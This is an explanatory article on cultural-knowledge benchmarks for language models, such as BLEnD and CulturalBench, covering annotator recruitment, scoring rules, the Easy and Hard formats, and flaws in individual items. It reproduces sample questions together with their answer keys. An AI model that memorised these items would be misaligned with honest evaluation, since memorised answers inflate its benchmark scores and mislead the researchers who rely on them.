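# Everyday cultural knowledge benchmarks written by native annotators

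## What do these benchmarks test, and why have local people write them?

Everyday cultural knowledge benchmarks test whether a language model knows the ordinary habits of people in a particular place. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a question. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to compare models. The questions in these benchmarks are deliberately mundane. One is about a common snack for preschool children, and the researchers repeat it for 16 countries and regions, changing only the place name. Another is about what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the four options include a tissue and a book. A third is about when guests should arrive at a well-planned birthday party in Peru, with options ranging from an hour early to half an hour late.

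The snack question comes from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), and the other two come from *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The Singapore question is based on the local habit of putting down a packet of tissues to hold a seat. A model that picks "tissue" shows only that it agrees with at least four of the five people who checked the question for Singapore. Some Singaporeans may never do this, and the model may still not mention the habit when a visitor asks for advice about lunch. A random guess among four options is also right a quarter of the time, so researchers give little weight to one correct answer and look at scores over hundreds of questions.

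The answer counted as correct, called the gold answer, comes from native annotators, people from the place in question who write, answer or check the questions. Datasets define "native" differently. BLEnD requires annotators to have spent more than half their lives in the place, while CulturalBench selects them by nationality and by where they mainly lived before age 18. Questions take two main forms. In a short-answer question, the model replies in a few words of its own, and a program looks for those words among the annotators' answers. When Myung and colleagues asked five Mexicans which street food people in Mexico like, all five wrote tacos, three added quesadillas and two added tamales, so a model can earn the point with any of these answers. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list of options.

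Researchers also sort languages by how much digital text and how many tools exist for training models. On the scale that Myung and colleagues use, English, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic are high-resource languages, while Assamese, Azerbaijani and Sundanese are at the low-resource end of their list. A region can be underrepresented, meaning that models have been trained on little text about it relative to its population, even when its language is fairly well supplied. North Korea is an example, because it shares a language with South Korea.

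### The case for local authors

People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, which linguists call reporting bias. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to customs. It suggests that people in India have little reason to mention which side of the car the driver sits on, because they find it trivial, while outsiders may mention it more often. If so, a model that learns from text will pick up unusual facts more readily than ordinary ones, and a researcher who searches the web for questions will have the same trouble.

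Yin and colleagues looked for this pattern in Wikipedia by counting how often a country's name appears together with its staple food. The words for the United States, bread and "staple food" occur together seven times in the English edition and three times in the Chinese one. The English edition has 7.6 times as many sentences, so the rate is more than three times as high in Chinese, which fits the theory. The result for China fits less well. China, rice and "staple food" occur together 25 times in English and three times in Chinese, so the two rates are almost equal. One concept and so few sentences cannot settle the matter, and the argument rests more on its plausibility than on these counts. Myung and colleagues take a similar view, describing birthday food, kitchen spices and school sports as common knowledge that is rare in easily collected online sources.

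A resident can supply such facts from memory. The other ways of getting questions are cheaper, and each has a weakness of its own.

Scraping questions from the web risks contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers already appear in the model's training data and inflate its score. *IndoCulture* (Koto, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and cites an earlier dataset, built largely from Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 92% even for cultures with little online text. That score suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, since easy questions would produce the same result. Questions newly written by local people avoid the problem at first, but once they are online, later models can train on them.

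If a model writes the questions, the test may inherit the gaps and stereotypes it ought to detect, as Chiu and colleagues argue. The best practical evidence comes from *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning for which 146 groups of researchers wrote examples in their own languages. Sixteen of the groups had a model write first drafts. Of the two that reported how many drafts passed their own checks, one kept 14.6% and the other 22.0%. A group working on Tamil tried leading models and found the drafts "consistently inadequate". These results show that native readers may have to discard most of what a model writes. However, the groups were judging general quality, so the results are only weak evidence about bias, and models have improved since then.

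The most common shortcut is to translate an existing benchmark. According to *Global PIQA*, nearly all prominent multilingual benchmarks began as English ones. Even a perfect translation can keep the assumptions of the original. *FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) gives an example of such an assumption from the early years of artificial intelligence, when researchers wrote out the typical sequence of events in a restaurant so that machines could reason about it. The sequence included leaving a tip, which is not customary in many countries.

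Translation can also introduce simple errors. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) labelled samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks. They found no valid examples among 250 from a machine-translated test. In another test, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text used the word for the bird. The sample from a test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland contained no severely flawed examples.

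One of their results complicates the case for local authors. A model drafted one of the Icelandic question sets from Wikipedia, and people then checked and corrected it. That set was much better than a similar one that nobody had checked. A native checker may therefore be nearly as good as a native author at ensuring sound language and correct answers. But an author also chooses what to ask about, and a checker who removes a bad question about weddings will not necessarily think to add one about tissues.

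### Customs, textbook facts and values

A question can be specific to a local culture and still have nothing to do with everyday life. For *CLIcK*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) collected 1,995 questions about the Korean language and Korean culture from six official examinations and a textbook for immigrants. They took the exam questions directly, had GPT-4 write others from the textbook, and had four native Korean speakers check the material. The questions cover history, constitutional law, geography and grammar as well as tradition and popular culture, and a Korean adult might well fail part of the test. The same adult could easily answer BLEnD's question about what people eat in a school cafeteria, to which four of the five South Korean annotators answered kimchi.

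An examination board publishes the correct answers to its questions, and anyone can check them in a textbook, but the only authority on a habit is the people who have it. BLEnD therefore asks its question writers to avoid factual questions as far as possible, and tells the people who answer that no answer is correct or incorrect. The researchers then mark models right or wrong against those same answers. This works as long as readers remember that a right mark means the model said something that local people also said.

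Some questions in these benchmarks cover local facts that are already documented. BLEnD includes a question about which foreign languages schools teach. CulturalBench has questions about how many seasons Bangladeshis traditionally recognise and what South Korean men can do in place of military service. A reader would find all three answers in an encyclopaedia, and a model could do well on these questions while knowing little about life at home or at work. A score on either benchmark therefore reflects knowledge of documented local facts as well as undocumented everyday knowledge.

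Several research groups study values rather than everyday knowledge by comparing models' replies with opinion polls. They mainly use the World Values Survey, where people in many countries answer questions about their beliefs, such as how important religion is in their lives. These questions have no correct answers, so researchers use the percentages of people who chose each answer to see whose opinions the model's replies resemble. In their review of the field, Chiu and colleagues treat this work separately from question answering and add that the surveys cover only a limited range of cultural concepts.

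People can describe what others around them do without thinking it is right. Someone in Taiwan might find it rude to ask about the pay for a new job, but can still report it if that is the question people ask most often. The same distinction applies to etiquette, though less obviously. CulturalBench asks how young Yoruba people in Nigeria traditionally greet their elders, and one option is that men prostrate themselves and women kneel. Although the question is about a rule, a person or model can answer it correctly without taking a position on whether young people should follow that rule.

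Some topics are hard to describe neutrally. BLEnD's guidelines tell writers not to ask who is more responsible for childcare at home, on the ground that the topic is very stereotypical. An accurate survey might well find a clear majority answer in many countries, but putting that answer in the key would mark a contested division of labour as correct, and a reader could easily mistake the description for an endorsement. Leaving such questions out keeps the test closer to neutral customs, but it also makes the test's picture of family life somewhat tidier than the real one.

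### From common sense to local knowledge

These datasets grew out of an old aim in artificial intelligence to give machines the common sense that people rely on when they talk to each other, such as knowing that dropped objects fall. Palta and Rudinger asked who the "most people" are that supposedly share this knowledge. Much of what researchers had treated as universal turned out to describe the country they lived in.

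GeoMLAMA was an early attempt to measure the difference, in 2022. Yin and colleagues recruited annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, who listed 16 concepts that exist everywhere but vary from place to place, such as the colour of a wedding dress. The annotators turned these into sentences with a blank. Yin and colleagues then kept the majority answers from a survey with 33 responses across the five countries. The set has 3,125 prompts but only about 125 distinct questions, each in five languages and five wordings.

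FORK followed in 2023 with 184 questions about food customs. One is about when in a meal people drink soup, which is before the main dish in the United States and after it in China. Its first author wrote all the questions, drawing on web searches, blogs and travel guides. Local people only reviewed them, two each from the United States, China and India. The two Indian reviewers agreed on about 76% of the answers and disagreed about tipping, which varies across the country.

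The two studies disagree on whether models default to American answers when no country is named. When Palta and Rudinger left the country unnamed, one English-language model chose the American answer in 28 of 31 cases. It also got all 13 questions with a stated American setting right, but only 16 of the 70 set elsewhere. Yin and colleagues, who tested models trained on many languages, found that without a country name most of them leaned towards Indian answers, with American ones poorly represented. The difference in training languages may explain the disagreement. All of these models are small and long out of date, so the results matter now mainly as a warning against assuming that every model defaults to American answers.

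In 2024 researchers built more detailed tests for single countries. CLIcK is a large Korean test that was not derived from English, and its exam questions allow models to be compared directly with human candidates. GPT-3.5, which had scored in the top 13% on the American SAT, scored in the bottom 11% of Korean test-takers.

IndoCulture came closer to everyday life. Koto and colleagues chose 22 writers from 58 applicants, two for each of eleven Indonesian provinces, all of whom had lived in their province for at least ten years. Each writer described a situation in one sentence, then wrote one correct continuation and two wrong ones. The wrong ones had to be plausible, and might be right in another province. The writer's partner from the same province then answered the question, and the team discarded it if the partner got it wrong. After further editing, 2,429 questions remained. IndoCulture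 reports that local people answer all of them correctly, which follows from discarding every question the partner missed.

IndoCulture also showed that asking about "people in Indonesia" can be too broad. Its writers marked 58% of the West Java questions and 90% of the South Sulawesi questions as specific to their province. *Common to Whom?* found similar variation in India, where only 39.4% of its 515 everyday questions drew the same answer from people in all five regions surveyed.

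BLEnD and CulturalBench, both first released in 2024, work mostly at the country level because they are meant to cover many places. BLEnD uses the same 500 questions about each of 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages, so researchers can compare places directly. CulturalBench covers 45 countries and regions in English, with 1,696 questions based on what people in each place thought worth asking.

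## How was BLEnD built, and how does it score an answer?

Myung and colleagues presented BLEnD at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Most of their design choices follow from the decision to ask the same questions in every region, and some of those choices reduced the benchmark's local detail.

### Writing the questions

At least two native annotators from each of the 16 places wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sports, family, education, work life, and a mixed category of holidays, celebrations and leisure. They wrote in their own language and added an English translation and an answer. The guidelines were to avoid yes-or-no questions and to choose topics with short, concrete answers. For example, annotators had to ask what time people leave work rather than whether they leave at half past five.

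This procedure yields at least 960 questions, even if the range of 10 to 15 applies to each place rather than each writer. The researchers cut them to 500 by removing duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, such as one containing a proper noun from that country. They turned the rest into templates, with "your country" as a placeholder for the name of a place. Food has the most templates, with 105, followed by holidays (92), sports (88), education (84), work life (68) and family (63).

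Cutting the country-specific questions removed some of what the writers knew best. A question about how families in Assam prepare for the festival of Bihu could not be included, because nobody in Mexico could answer it. Bihu can appear only in answers, and all five Assamese annotators named it as a holiday on which families reunite. The filter was not very strict, however. The set for China includes a question about what people eat during Ramadan, which few people there observe, and the set for Greece has one about Halloween.

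Native speakers then translated the templates for every place except the United States and the United Kingdom. The other 14 places each have 500 questions in English and 500 in a local language, which brings the benchmark's total to 15,000 short-answer questions. For every place except North Korea, at least one of the paper's authors who came from there and spoke the language inspected the data. For North Korea, a South Korean researcher who studies the North Korean language helped instead.

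Translation sometimes changed the question. One English template is about the most important perk employers usually offer. In the Korean version for North Korea, the question is which of three benefits (social distribution, commendations and resort holidays) matters most. The North Korean annotators gave those three answers and no others. The change makes sense for a country with few private employers, but it turned an open question into a choice among three, so the answers are not fully comparable with those from other places.

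### Finding people to answer

The people who supplied the answers had to come from the place, have lived there for more than half their lives, and be native speakers of its language. For eight of the 16 places, Myung and colleagues found them on Prolific, an online platform where people do research tasks for pay. Between 40 people (for Indonesia) and 119 (for the United Kingdom) took part in each, so different questions went to different groups of five. Prolific had too few people from Algeria, Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, North Korea, northern Nigeria, South Korea and West Java, so the researchers recruited five people directly for each, and the same five answered all 500 questions.

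In such a small group, one person's circumstances can affect the whole set of answers. All five Ethiopians were men, and four of them had a master's degree. All five annotators from Assam were women. In Azerbaijan and West Java, everyone was under 30. One BLEnD question is about what retired men do for leisure, and the five annotators in Azerbaijan were at least a generation too young to answer it from experience.

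The Prolific groups are larger but have their own bias. Only one of the 59 Chinese annotators and four of the 50 Iranians had spent their whole lives in their country, compared with 90 of the 119 Britons. The residence rule allows a 35-year-old who emigrated at 20 to take part, and that person may remember school lunches well but know little about office life in their home country.

Three of the five North Korean annotators did not meet even this rule, because they had lived in the country for less than half their lives. All five were in their forties or fifties. Myung and colleagues accepted them because so few candidates were available. Their answers are probably the best anyone could have collected at the time, but they partly describe the country as the annotators remember it.

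### Collecting and merging the answers

Each Prolific task had 30 questions on one topic. Annotators answered in their native language, without search engines or AI services. They gave one short answer, or up to three if one was not enough. They could also reply that the question did not apply to their culture, that it had no specific answer, or that they did not know, or they could give another reason for not answering.

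When someone chose "I don't know", the researchers discarded the response and asked another person, until they had five valid responses or more than five people had said they did not know. In places with only five annotators, there was nobody else to ask. The instructions also warned annotators that overusing "I don't know" could get their work rejected, which gave those who were paid a reason to guess.

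One or two people from each place then reviewed the responses. They removed answers that made no sense, usually because someone had misread the question, and grouped different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep". They also translated everything into English. Each question now has a list of distinct answers, with the number of annotators who gave each one.

### What the agreement figures mean

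On average, 3.16 of the five annotators gave the most popular answer to a question, but agreement varied widely between questions. All five Azerbaijani annotators named doner kebab as a street food that people like. When Greek annotators were asked what families do with a child at weekends, their answers were a stroll, the cinema and the playground, with one vote each.

Annotators who leave out an answer don't necessarily disagree with it. A Mexican who writes only "quesadillas" may know that people also like tacos. Annotators could give several answers, so more than one answer can be unanimous. All five South Koreans, for example, named both the autumn festival Chuseok and Lunar New Year as holidays on which families gather. Agreement was also hard to reach because annotators had to come up with the same answer without seeing any options. CulturalBench's annotators choose from a list, which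 makes agreement easier, so its rule that four of five must agree is not directly comparable with BLEnD's 3.16. BLEnD doesn't filter its short-answer questions by agreement.

The other main statistic is the number of "I don't know" responses, which averaged 1.01 per question. The average ranged from 0.42 in South Korea to 1.91 in northern Nigeria and was higher for sports and holidays than for other topics. Myung and colleagues suggest that some of the sports and holidays in the questions are little known in certain places. This is a predictable result of using the same templates everywhere. For holidays in northern Nigeria the average was 2.48, so about half of the annotators could not answer a typical holiday question.

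"I don't know" responses also affect the agreement figures. Northern Nigeria has the lowest average top vote, 2.78, but nearly two of the five people couldn't answer, which left only about three to vote. South Korea has the highest, 3.50, and the fewest "I don't know" responses. These two averages therefore don't show that customs vary more in northern Nigeria than in South Korea.

### Scoring a short answer

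The street food question shows how the scoring works. If four Americans wrote "hot dog", "hot dogs", "hotdogs" and "a hot dog", a reviewer would merge these into one answer with four votes. Those four responses are made up, but the merged counts below are from BLEnD.

| Place | Most frequent answers to the street food question, with votes |
|---|---|
| United States | hot dogs 4, hamburger 1, tacos 1 |
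| Mexico | tacos 5, quesadillas 3, tamales 2 |
| Azerbaijan | doner kebab 5 |
| Assam | panipuri 4, dumplings 4, tea 1 |
| Northern Nigeria | fried bean cake 3, flatbread 2, rice 1 |
| Algeria | couscous 4, chakhchoukha 2, rishta 1 |

The researchers put each question to a model with two different prompts. One simply requests an answer. The other tells the model to act as a person from the place who is explaining their culture to a foreigner. A reply earns one point if it contains any answer on the annotators' list and nothing if it does not. Before comparing them, a program reduces words to a basic form, so that "hot dog" matches "hot dogs", and removes accents in languages such as Spanish and Greek. It ignores questions that three or more annotators could not answer. The score for a place with one prompt is then

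score = 100 × (replies that contain a listed answer) ÷ (questions counted)

and the final score is the average for the two prompts.

The number of votes for an answer does not affect the score. A model that answers "tacos" for the United States gets the same point as one that answers "hot dogs", although only one American mentioned tacos. With so few annotators this leniency is reasonable, since an answer from one person in five may be very common in the country as a whole. But a high score does not show that a model knows the most typical answer. Answers that the five people happened not to mention earn nothing, including "pizza" for the United States, which some Americans would surely consider correct.

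A longer list of accepted answers gives a model more ways to be right. The lists average 4.38 answers per question for the United States and 2.55 for Ethiopia, which may widen the gap between the two countries' scores. But list length cannot be the main cause of low scores in general, because Assam has the longest lists, at an average of 4.65 answers, and models score poorly on its questions too.

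### Turning the same answers into multiple choice

Models often replied to the short-answer questions in long sentences, especially in languages where they followed instructions poorly. Myung and colleagues therefore built a multiple-choice version that is easier to score. It exists only in English, because its options come from many countries and translating them all would have taken much more work.

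They first removed questions that did not suit the format. If annotators in even one country had marked a question as not applicable, they dropped it for every country. They also removed questions that more than three annotators could not answer, and those for which every answer had a single vote, because then no answer was typical. The Greek question about weekends was removed for this last reason, but it stays in the short-answer set, where a model can earn the point by answering with a stroll, the cinema or the playground.

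The correct option is the answer with the most votes, which for the United States is "hot dogs". In Assam, panipuri and dumplings tied, so the rules call for separate versions of the question, one with each as the correct option. An answer can win without a majority. Two of the British annotators named a bonus as the most important perk at work and the other answers got one vote each, so a bonus is the correct option for the United Kingdom.

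The wrong options are answers that at least two people in another country gave. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared each candidate with all the answers from annotators in the target country. It rejected any candidate that meant the same as one of those answers or was a broader or narrower term for it, such as "fruit" for "apple". An answer from the target country is therefore excluded even if only one person gave it. For example, five annotators in Mexico named tacos, but tacos cannot be a wrong option for the United States because one American also named them.

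Each item takes at most one wrong option from any one country, and the four options appear in alphabetical order. An item for the United States might thus offer doner kebab, fried bean cake, hot dogs and panipuri. (The votes behind these options are real, but this particular combination is illustrative.)

A model can answer this item without knowing anything about street food in America. It only has to recognise that the other three dishes belong to Azerbaijan, northern Nigeria and Assam, or that hot dogs are the most American option. The format mainly tests whether a model can tell countries apart. A harder question would pair hot dogs with a food that Americans eat often but rarely buy on the street, but the rules for choosing options do not produce questions of that kind.

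Some items are probably easier still. If fewer than three foreign answers were available, GPT-4 made up the missing options, and it was told to make them sensible but not a possible answer from any country. GPT-4 was also tested on the benchmark, and it scored highest. Helping to build the items may have given it a small advantage, although it did not decide which options were correct.

When more than three foreign answers were available, the researchers used every possible combination of three. Five foreign answers give ten combinations, so one template can produce many nearly identical items. At most 500 templates became 37,557 multiple-choice questions this way. The growth was uneven across places and topics. Iran has the most items, 3,699, and 2,135 of them (58%) are about holidays, celebrations or leisure, compared with 18% in the short-answer set. If every item counts equally, that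 topic largely determines a model's multiple-choice score for Iran. At the other extreme, West Java has only 20 items about family life.

Despite these differences, the two formats rank the places in much the same way. Myung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, between each place's average score on the English short-answer questions and its average score on the multiple-choice questions. Models score higher on multiple choice but do worst on largely the same places, so the multiple-choice version is a good substitute for identifying those places. The correlation is much weaker evidence of whether a model that picks the right option could have produced the answer unaided.

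### The extension to 33 locales

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on shared data. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 locales, each pairing a language with a place. The additions include four locales for Singapore (English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil), as well as Moroccan Arabic, Basque, Irish, Japanese and Ecuadorian Spanish. The paper reports 17 new locales but lists 18.

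The paper also labels the West Java set Javanese, but the set's original language is Sundanese, as the "su" in its code indicates. Scores for this set are therefore evidence about Sundanese rather than Javanese, a separate language that has far more speakers and is spoken mainly in the centre and east of the island.

A language lead, a native speaker on the core research team, ran the work for each new locale. Each lead recruited at least five people who had spent at least half their lives in the region. The team used Prolific for Japan, France and Australia, and the leads found people directly for languages with few speakers on the platform. Candidates took a 30-question qualification test, and the main task included attention checks.

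Annotators were still not allowed to use search engines or language models. The ban matters because an annotator who consults a chatbot may put a model's answer into the answer key, and other models would then earn points for agreeing with it. The researchers had no sure way to enforce the ban, particularly when annotators worked at home.

People in the new locales answered questions but did not write any. The leads' teams translated the existing English templates or adapted versions that already existed in English, Spanish or Arabic. For Australia, they used the American version and changed the country name. People from the original 16 places had already decided which parts of life to ask about, so Irish and Japanese annotators decided only what counts as a correct answer. A Bulgarian might receive a question about the East Asian Mid-Autumn Festival and could only reply that it did not apply.

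The rules for merging answers became more explicit. Reviewers combined "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" apart, and if a question asked about fruit, they removed answers such as "noodles". They also listed alternative spellings and synonyms so that a model would not lose a point for using one.

Ousidhoum and colleagues again scored short answers by matching words, and they avoided measures that give credit for similar meaning. In their breakfast example, a croissant is close in meaning to bread or cake, but a model that answers "cake" has missed the local habit. Because the matching is so strict, it also rejects some answers that a local person would accept.

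In the multiple-choice track, the same English question often appears for several regions with different options. One competing team found that the order of the options affected its results, and Ousidhoum and colleagues relate this to the repetition of questions. In their view, the repetition forces a model to reason about the region, because it cannot rely on one memorised answer. That is a fair defence of using answers from other countries as wrong options, but a model can still use the shortcut of picking the option most strongly associated with the country.

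### Did anyone check the finished questions?

Chiu and colleagues criticise BLEnD for not having people verify its final questions. Their table comparing CulturalBench with earlier datasets lists 0 of BLEnD's 500 questions as verified. They sent every CulturalBench question to annotators in its final form.

The criticism is somewhat too severe for the short-answer questions. Five people from each place read every question and could say that it did not apply, and one or two more reviewed the answers. A question that made no sense locally had a good chance of drawing several "I don't know" responses, although this was not a formal check.

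This process could miss a translation that made sense but changed the question. One template is about a popular weekend activity for a family with a child, but the Hausa version for northern Nigeria asks, roughly, which housework children most like to do at the weekend. Three annotators answered sweeping and one answered washing, which are sensible answers to that question. The English version has the same answer key, so a model that suggests visiting relatives gets no point. Something similar seems to have happened with the question about street food in Algeria. The Arabic version is about popular or traditional dishes, which would explain why four people answered couscous.

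The criticism applies more strongly to the multiple-choice questions, which a program assembled from these answers with GPT-4's help. There are 37,557 of these questions, so the count of 500 understates the problem. The original paper doesn't mention any step where a local person checked that a finished question had one right option and three wrong ones.

The SemEval extension added a review stage in which annotators for the new locales checked that each automatically generated item had only one correct answer, the intended one. They flagged items with two correct options for removal. They could propose a better answer if no option was correct, and suggest improvements if an alternative was clearly better. A northern Nigerian reviewer would probably have objected to an English question about family weekends that gave "sweeping" as the correct answer.

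This addresses much of the complaint for the new locales, but not for the items Myung and colleagues released in 2024. It is also a looser test than Chiu and colleagues applied, because it doesn't require four of five people to independently choose the same answer.

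## How was CulturalBench built, and why is its hard version hard?

CulturalBench's writers, unlike BLEnD's, could ask about customs that exist in only one place. Chiu and colleagues presented the full set of 1,696 questions in July 2025. The questions cover 17 topics, from food preferences to greetings, and come in an Easy and a Hard version. Models do far better on the Easy version, although both contain the same questions.

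### From a custom to a question

A person described a custom from experience, and an AI helper turned the description into a question with four options. The person then tested the question on a language model and revised it until it was difficult for the model. Researchers call this red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

In *CulturalTeaming*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) piloted this method in one-hour workshops with 45 people, mostly computer science students. Participants tried to write questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, would answer incorrectly. After each attempt, they saw which option the model chose and how confident it was, so they could tell how close they were to getting a wrong answer. One group worked without further help. The other gave an AI helper a one-sentence scenario to turn into a question, then received hints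 for revising it from GPT-4, a stronger model. Suggested strategies included negating the question and replacing words with synonyms.

People who had drafting help took an average of 162 seconds to write a first version, compared with 183 seconds for people without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with help made about seven more revisions per person and wrote more of the questions that almost all of the nine tested models got wrong. People without hints tended to run out of ideas and start again with a new topic.

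People supplied the customs in CulturalBench's questions, but an AI helper drafted the first wording and the answer options. Writers could change any of the draft, and local people later checked the result. Chiu and colleagues call the questions human-written, which is fair for the customs but less so for the wording and options. A wrong option that a model invented may be easy for another model to recognise as wrong.

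Revising a question to challenge a model can also make it harder without making it a better test of local knowledge. In the pilot, the questions that most models got wrong often had a complicated structure or subtly wrong options. On a question about etiquette at a company dinner in South Korea, most models chose a wrong option, which was to hold the glass with both hands when a younger person pours. The custom applies when the person pouring is older, so this question does test detailed knowledge of the custom.

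Other questions are closer to riddles. One in CulturalBench's public data asks what happens in Israel when "a person of a specific gender" reaches an age between 11 and 13, not including 11 and 13. The age must be 12, which points to the Jewish coming-of-age ceremony for girls. The boys' ceremony is one of the wrong options. A model that can describe both ceremonies could still answer incorrectly because of the wording.

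Negation causes worse problems in another question, "What is not an uncommon aspect in Nigeria?", which literally asks for something common. The answer key lists celebrating Thanksgiving as correct and an emphasis on community as incorrect. That makes little sense unless the annotators thought the question asked what is uncommon. If they did, a model that understands the double negative will probably be marked wrong.

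### Which questions survived

The researchers collected more than 3,600 questions and kept more than 3,000 after reviewing them. Five people who met the benchmark's rules on nationality and childhood residence then answered each remaining question, and could tick several options if more than one seemed right. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five ticked the same option.

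This rule removed over 1,300 questions, more than 40% of those sent to the annotators. Four votes are weak evidence about a whole country, but the rule does remove questions on which local people clearly disagree. It also removes some good questions about customs that vary by age, class or district.

Selecting people by nationality could go wrong when a question was about a smaller group. Five people from across the United Kingdom may not know a Welsh custom, so their disagreement would be weak evidence that the question was bad. For such questions, the researchers ran a second round with people from the group itself, such as residents of Wales.

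The agreement rule does not filter out near-duplicate questions. The public data include two almost identical questions about how to hand someone an object respectfully in Malaysia. Both have the same correct answer, the right hand or both hands, and they differ mainly in their wrong options, so a model can earn two points for the same custom.

The public data also differ from the final paper's set of 1,696 questions. In November 2025, the dataset page by Chiu and colleagues still described an earlier release of 1,227 questions. Of these, 211 are about five places in East Asia and only 27 are about the United States and Canada combined, so an overall score depends much more on East Asia than on North America. Scores on this smaller release may also not be comparable with results for the full set.

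### One choice or four judgements

In the Easy version, a model sees the question with all four options and picks one. In the Hard version, it sees the question with one option at a time and judges whether that option is true or false. It gets credit for the question only if all four judgements are right. The 1,696 questions become 6,784 judgements, but the score is still the percentage of questions answered correctly.

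The table shows how this works for a question about drinks and paying for a meal in South Korea. It uses the real answer key and invented model replies.

| Option | Answer key | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays for their own meal and drinks | false | false |
| Younger people pour drinks for elders, and the elders pay | true | true |
| The older person always pays, whoever did the inviting | false | true |
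| Everyone splits the bill evenly | false | false |

This model's answers reflect a rough knowledge of what happens at a Korean dinner. In the Easy version it would probably pick the second option, which is the most accurate of the four. In the Hard version it gets no point because it also accepted the third option, which overstates the same custom.

Random guessing earns 25% in the Easy version. In the Hard version, a model that tosses a coin for each judgement gets all four right with a probability of

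0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

Most questions have one correct option out of four, so a slightly better guesser would say "true" a quarter of the time. It would still score only about 10.5% on those questions.

In the results published in 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the Easy version. Scores on the Hard version ranged from 28.7% to about 61.5%. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these figures are now more useful for understanding the test than for judging what current models can do.

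A score of 61.5% sounds like frequent ignorance, but the scoring rule turns a few errors into many lost points. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of being right on every judgement, and that one error does not make another more or less likely. Its score would then be *p*⁴, and

*p* = 0.615^(1/4) ≈ 0.886.

So a model that is right on about 89 of every 100 separate judgements could end up with 61.5%.

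The assumption of independence is doubtful because all four judgements are about the same custom. A model that knows the custom will tend to get all of them right. One that confuses two options may make two errors at once, by accepting the wrong one and rejecting the right one. When errors cluster, fewer questions contain an error, so a model can score 61.5% with a lower accuracy on single judgements. The highest accuracy consistent with that score is 90.4%, which would require exactly one error in every failed question. The 88.6% estimate is therefore close to the upper limit, and the true accuracy could be well below it.

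Accuracy on single judgements would be a poor score, because a model that always answered "false" would get three of the four judgements right on a typical question, or 75%, without knowing anything. Requiring all four to be right gives that model zero on every question that has a correct option. The stricter rule is sensible, even though it makes the final percentages look alarming.

### How much do shortcuts explain?

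Chiu and colleagues designed the Hard version partly because multiple-choice questions let a model guess from associations. They measured this problem with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or phrase, so that related phrases have similar embeddings. For each question, they chose the option whose embedding was closest to that of the country's name, without using the question's text. This method was right 40.4% of the time.

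Some of the questions can be answered by picking the option most strongly linked to the country. In one about what Indians traditionally prefer for temporary skin decoration, the options are henna, stickers, airbrushing and permanent ink, and only henna has a strong link to India. Another question is which language people mainly speak in Japan. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions have the same weakness.

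In the Hard version, a model can't compare the four options and choose the one most closely linked to the country. It has to judge whether henna is right without seeing stickers as an alternative. It may still accept henna because of the association, but it also has to reject each of the other three options separately.

The shortcut is too weak to account for most of the difference between the two versions. Suppose o1 used it on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, and that the shortcut worked 40.4% of the time on those questions too. To reach 89.6%, o1 would still have to answer about 83% of the questions correctly without the shortcut, far more than 61.5%. However, a large model may be better at matching things to countries than a simple comparison of embeddings, so the 83% could be too high.

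The order of the options may offer another shortcut. Of the first 25 questions in the public data, 22 have a single correct option. That option comes first in ten of them and last in only one. This sample is too small to establish a pattern, but if the Easy version uses the same order, a model that tends to choose the first option would score higher. The order makes no difference when a model judges each option separately.

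Much of the remaining difference probably comes from no longer being able to compare answers. Whether an answer is acceptable often depends on the alternatives. In a question about how people in Spain prefer to cook eggs, omelette is the correct answer and scrambled eggs is a wrong one. Someone who sees both can choose the more typical dish. If they see only scrambled eggs, they have to decide how popular a dish must be to count as preferred, and the question gives no threshold.

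Some options marked wrong are nearly right. In a question about a traditional greeting between old schoolmates in Egypt, the correct answer is "El salam aliko", and "Greetings of peace upon you" is marked wrong even though it is close to an English translation of the same greeting. In the Easy version, a model can choose the Arabic wording because it is what people actually say. In the Hard version, the model judges the English wording on its own and loses the point if it accepts it, which it has good reason to do.

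The Easy score probably overstates what a model knows because it includes some undeserved successes. The Hard version removes one kind of undeserved success but adds one kind of undeserved failure, so its score is probably too low.

### Questions with several correct answers

Annotators could tick more than one option, so some questions have several majority answers. Chiu and colleagues call these 142 questions multi-mode. In the public data, for example, a firm handshake and three kisses on the cheeks are both correct answers to how people in Lebanon welcome each other, but a single kiss is incorrect. The other 1,554 questions have one majority answer and are called single-mode.

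On average, models scored 49.6% on the single-mode questions and only 20.9% on the multi-mode ones. Chiu and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' tendency to settle on one typical answer. In their example, a question asks which utensils Chinese people usually use, and a model that settles on chopsticks will reject others that local people also use every day.

The explanation is plausible, and it describes a failing that would matter to users. A visitor to Lebanon who has heard only about handshakes may be surprised to be greeted with kisses. The gap is also too large to blame on the small number of multi-mode questions. But the averages don't show whether the models mostly rejected correct options, as the explanation requires, or mostly accepted wrong ones, which would be closer to the opposite problem.

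Another possible cause is that customs with several common forms are harder to learn. The answer key may also be less certain for these questions, since an option that two of the five annotators ticked has some local support but no majority. Some of the wording is also awkward. One multi-mode question asks which "common tools" people in India do not use to eat, and the key accepts both chopsticks and a knife and fork. A model could reject the knife and fork because many Indians do use them, at least in restaurants.

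The strict scoring also enlarges the gap. Under the same assumption of independent judgements, a score of 49.6% requires about 84% accuracy on each judgement and a score of 20.9% requires about 68%. The difference in accuracy per judgement is still considerable, but it is 16 percentage points rather than 29.

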